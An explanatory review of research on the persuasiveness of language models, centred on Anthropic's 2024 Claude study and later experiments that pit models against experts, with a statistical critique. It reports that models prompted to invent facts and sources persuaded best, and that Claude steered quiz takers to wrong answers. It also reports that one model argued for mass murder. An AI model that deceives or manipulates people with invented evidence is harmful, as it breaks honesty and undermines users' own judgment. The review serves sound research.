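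Each model wrote four arguments per claim, each from a different prompt. One prompt asked for an argument that would convince a doubtful or hostile reader. Another told the model to act as an expert persuader and to mix logic with appeals to emotion and credibility. A third asked for logical reasoning, and the last let the model invent facts, statistics and "credible" sources.

A reader saw a claim, rated their support for it from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read one argument for it and rated their support again. An argument's persuasiveness score is the second rating minus the first, averaged over its readers. For example, if one reader moves from 4 to 5 after reading an argument by Opus that emotional AI companions should be regulated, and the argument's two other readers don't change their ratings, it scores one third of a point. Opus's overall score is the average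 for its 224 arguments.

This design gives 168 human arguments and 1,120 model arguments, or 3,864 ratings with three readers per argument. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) reports 3,939 ratings in the dataset Anthropic released. The control condition may account for the difference. The study had 3,832 participants, so most readers probably rated only one argument.

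As a control, Anthropic showed people arguments by Claude 2 against indisputable facts, such as that water freezes at 0°C at standard pressure. This was meant to catch changes in ratings that had nothing to do with persuasion, such as those caused by careless answers. The average change was close to zero, so carelessness alone did not push ratings up. The control is less useful for detecting politeness, because a participant who wants to please the researchers can report a small change of mind about space exploration, where no answer is wrong, and still not change their answer about the freezing point of water. Anthropic acknowledged that some people may have felt they ought to appear persuaded. That would inflate all the scores, but it would not obviously favour the models over the human writers.

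### Results

Newer models scored higher than older ones in both classes. Haiku beat Claude Instant 1.2, and Opus beat Claude 2, which beat Claude 1.3. The human arguments scored highest, but their lead over Opus was not statistically significant. Anthropic showed the average scores in a bar chart but gave only their order in the text.

Most readers either did not change their rating or raised it by one point. Anthropic suspected that the first rating acted as an anchor, since people who have just given a rating may not want to move far from it.

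The prompt that allowed invented facts produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Logic and evidence, even false evidence, worked better than rhetoric and emotion. Anthropic suggested that readers may not always check what they are told.

The researchers also tried using models in place of human readers. The models' ratings correlated poorly with people's, perhaps because models favoured their own arguments or agreed too readily with whatever they read. Measuring persuasion therefore still required recruiting people.

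### How far the results support the conclusions

Anthropic concluded that Opus was "roughly as persuasive as humans". The test it used can find no difference either because there is none or because the sample is too small. Opus's score is based on about 672 ratings and the human score on about 504. Assuming that individual changes have a standard deviation of one point, which fits the pattern of small changes, the margin of error on the gap between the two averages is about 0.12 points. The test could easily miss a real human lead of 0.1 points, which would not be trivial because the average change was probably less than one point. To show equality, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how small a gap would count as no difference, and then show that the true gap was smaller.

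The trend across generations is better supported, but Anthropic conflates size with capability when it says that models become more persuasive "as models get larger and more capable". Successive Claude models differ in their training as well as their size, and the study did not give their sizes. It shows that newer Claude models wrote more persuasive arguments but does not establish the reason.

The human writers were not experts in persuasion. Anthropic said that experts might outdo both these writers and the models, but that this would not affect the comparison among its own models. That is correct, but "human level" here means the level of survey participants competing for a bonus.

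Averaging over four prompts probably understates what Opus could do, since someone who wanted to persuade would pick the best prompt. Anthropic averaged because different models do well with different prompts, and it also published the results for each prompt. The human average has the same weakness, because it includes the worst writers along with the best.

Anthropic also listed limits that reanalyzing its data could not remove. The study covered single arguments in English, on topics chosen with Americans in mind. It measured participants' opinions immediately after they read an argument and did not track their later beliefs or behavior.

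### Reception and usage rules

Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* reported that the result had surprised the researchers. It also noted that, because the study used less polarised topics, it was unclear how chatbots might affect the most contentious debates in an election year. But its headline presented a non-significant difference as equality. Tom's Guide's *Claude 3 AI is almost as good as a human at persuading* was closer to the data on this, but told readers that model size matters, which the study could not show. The most useful criticism came from researchers who ran larger experiments.

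In the post, Anthropic set out its rules on persuasive content. It banned spam and fraud, coordinated fake activity, passing off Claude's output as human writing, and any use for lobbying or political campaigning, including honest campaigning. Anthropic enforced these rules with automated checks and manual review, and took additional measures for elections.

### Whether larger models persuade better

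Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, tested the effect of model size more directly. In April and May 2024 they showed 25,982 American adults either no message or a single message of about 150 to 250 words on one of ten policy issues. Human researchers wrote some of the messages, and 24 models, including Claude 3 Opus, wrote the other 720. The team gave the open models the same further training to make the effect of size easier to see. Participants gave their opinion only once, after any message, which avoids the anchoring that Anthropic worried about.

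A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points, and the fitted line rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the model's parameter count. Each tenfold increase in model size would therefore add only about 2.9 points, a sharply diminishing return. Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

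A logarithmic curve never stops rising, so the formula does not itself imply a ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues based that prediction on the finding that larger models did better mainly because they more reliably wrote coherent text that stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once the analysis accounted for this, size no longer had a significant effect, and the best models already scored perfectly on these requirements. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that Anthropic's trend arose partly because older Claude models met these requirements less reliably.

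In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models in 2025. GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points with a single message and by 3.6 points more in conversation. A tenfold increase in model scale added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. Giving a model personal information about the user added less than half a point.

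Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence was most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. This instruction also made some models less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time with that instruction, compared with 78% under other prompts.

When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. Anthropic's deceptive prompt explicitly invited statistics and sources, so it may have outperformed the other prompts because its arguments seemed better informed rather than because they were false. The Llama experiment was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

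### Paid and expert opponents

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 1,242 participants either took a ten-question quiz, with a reward for correct answers, or earned money by persuading a quiz taker to choose an assigned answer, right or wrong. Some quiz takers faced Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of a person. An earlier version, led by Schoenegger, was titled *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. The current version cites Anthropic's study as evidence about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, neither of which Anthropic tested.

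Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9% when a human did. The gap was wider when the assigned answer was wrong. People working alone got 70% of questions right, compared with 62% when a human misled them and 55% when Claude did.

Claude's advantage shrank during the quiz, from about 13 percentage points at the start by about one point with each question. The decline occurred mainly on questions where Claude was arguing for the wrong answer, and Liu and colleagues found evidence that people learned to distrust it after catching it misleading them. Anthropic's study tested single arguments, so it could not detect such a change. The Chinese model DeepSeek v3 did not significantly beat the human persuaders overall.

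*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies from the research up to May 2025, with 17,422 participants, and found that models and people were about equally persuasive on average (a standardised difference of 0.02). Anthropic's study was not among the seven. Results varied widely between studies, and several used GPT-3, so the average is weak evidence about newer models.

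*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared newer models with political advertising. In two experiments with 19,145 people, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, a chat with a model raised support by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. The chats ran about seven turns and the video lasted at most a minute, so the format may explain much of the gap, though the comparison is realistic for a campaign deciding what to buy. The instruction to supply information, which had worked well in the British experiments, made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

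*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) included expert persuaders, who were missing from Anthropic's study. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with a model or a human. The table shows how much each group changed people's opinions, compared with a chat on a neutral subject, and how much more the models changed them.

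| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random survey participants | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues seven days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves. Forty-three of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after, but the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant.

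The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and speed. The unrestricted models wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, the AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the conditions, the number of claims closely correlated with the change in opinion, whether or not the claims were true.

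This helps reconcile the 2026 result with Anthropic's. In 2024, people and models both wrote about 250 words and nobody was waiting for a reply, so the design removed the advantage that later made models more persuasive in live chat. Models can roughly match people on a fixed-length essay and still have a large lead in conversation, and Anthropic had said that a more interactive test might produce higher scores.

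### Effects on behaviour and outside experiments

Anthropic had also asked whether persuasive arguments change what people do. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6p per person, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3p. The conversations were typed, which probably suited the model better than people whose experience came from canvassing.

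A change of opinion does not guarantee action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with models led people to sign petitions and donate. But according to Hackenburg and colleagues' summary of the work, effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and conversations dense with information were less effective at producing action.

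Most of the effect on opinion also wears off. Hackenburg's team contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. A follow-up on donations after about four and a half months found no remaining effect from the AI or the human persuaders.

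Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use superhuman persuasion, its results should be visible by now, and they are not. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks that AI's advantage probably does not extend to the wider world. One possible reason is that participants were paid for their attention, for a median of 14 minutes in the attitude experiments, and few voters will give a campaign's chatbot that long. But the lack of visible results is not strong evidence of safety, because a lasting shift of two points could decide a close election and still be hard to detect.

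Anthropic said in 2024 that it was already extending its persuasion work to dialogue, but it does not appear to have published that follow-up. The closest later work is its analysis of about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, which looked for cases where the chatbot might undermine users' control over their own decisions. The Decoder reported that most conversations on personal matters were helpful, but that users at first rated the troubling ones positively. Those ratings are a reason not to rely on users' own reports. The analysis did not repeat the before-and-after test used in 2024.

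### Persuasion in developers' risk policies

As evidence of AI's persuasive ability grew, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its main policy on severe risks. The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked four risk categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three categories and does not include persuasion. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns it to the company's rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue, and that AI's persuasive power in politics was still contested. The expert comparisons of 2026 have since settled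 part of that dispute, at least for text conversations.

How well rules on use work depends partly on whether a model refuses harmful requests, and this varies greatly between developers. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted fewer than 10% of requests to argue for clearly harmful things, while Gemini 3 Pro attempted almost all of them, including arguments for mass murder and torture. Such controls largely don't apply to downloadable models. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by generating a dozen or more candidate replies at each turn and having a second model pick the most convincing.
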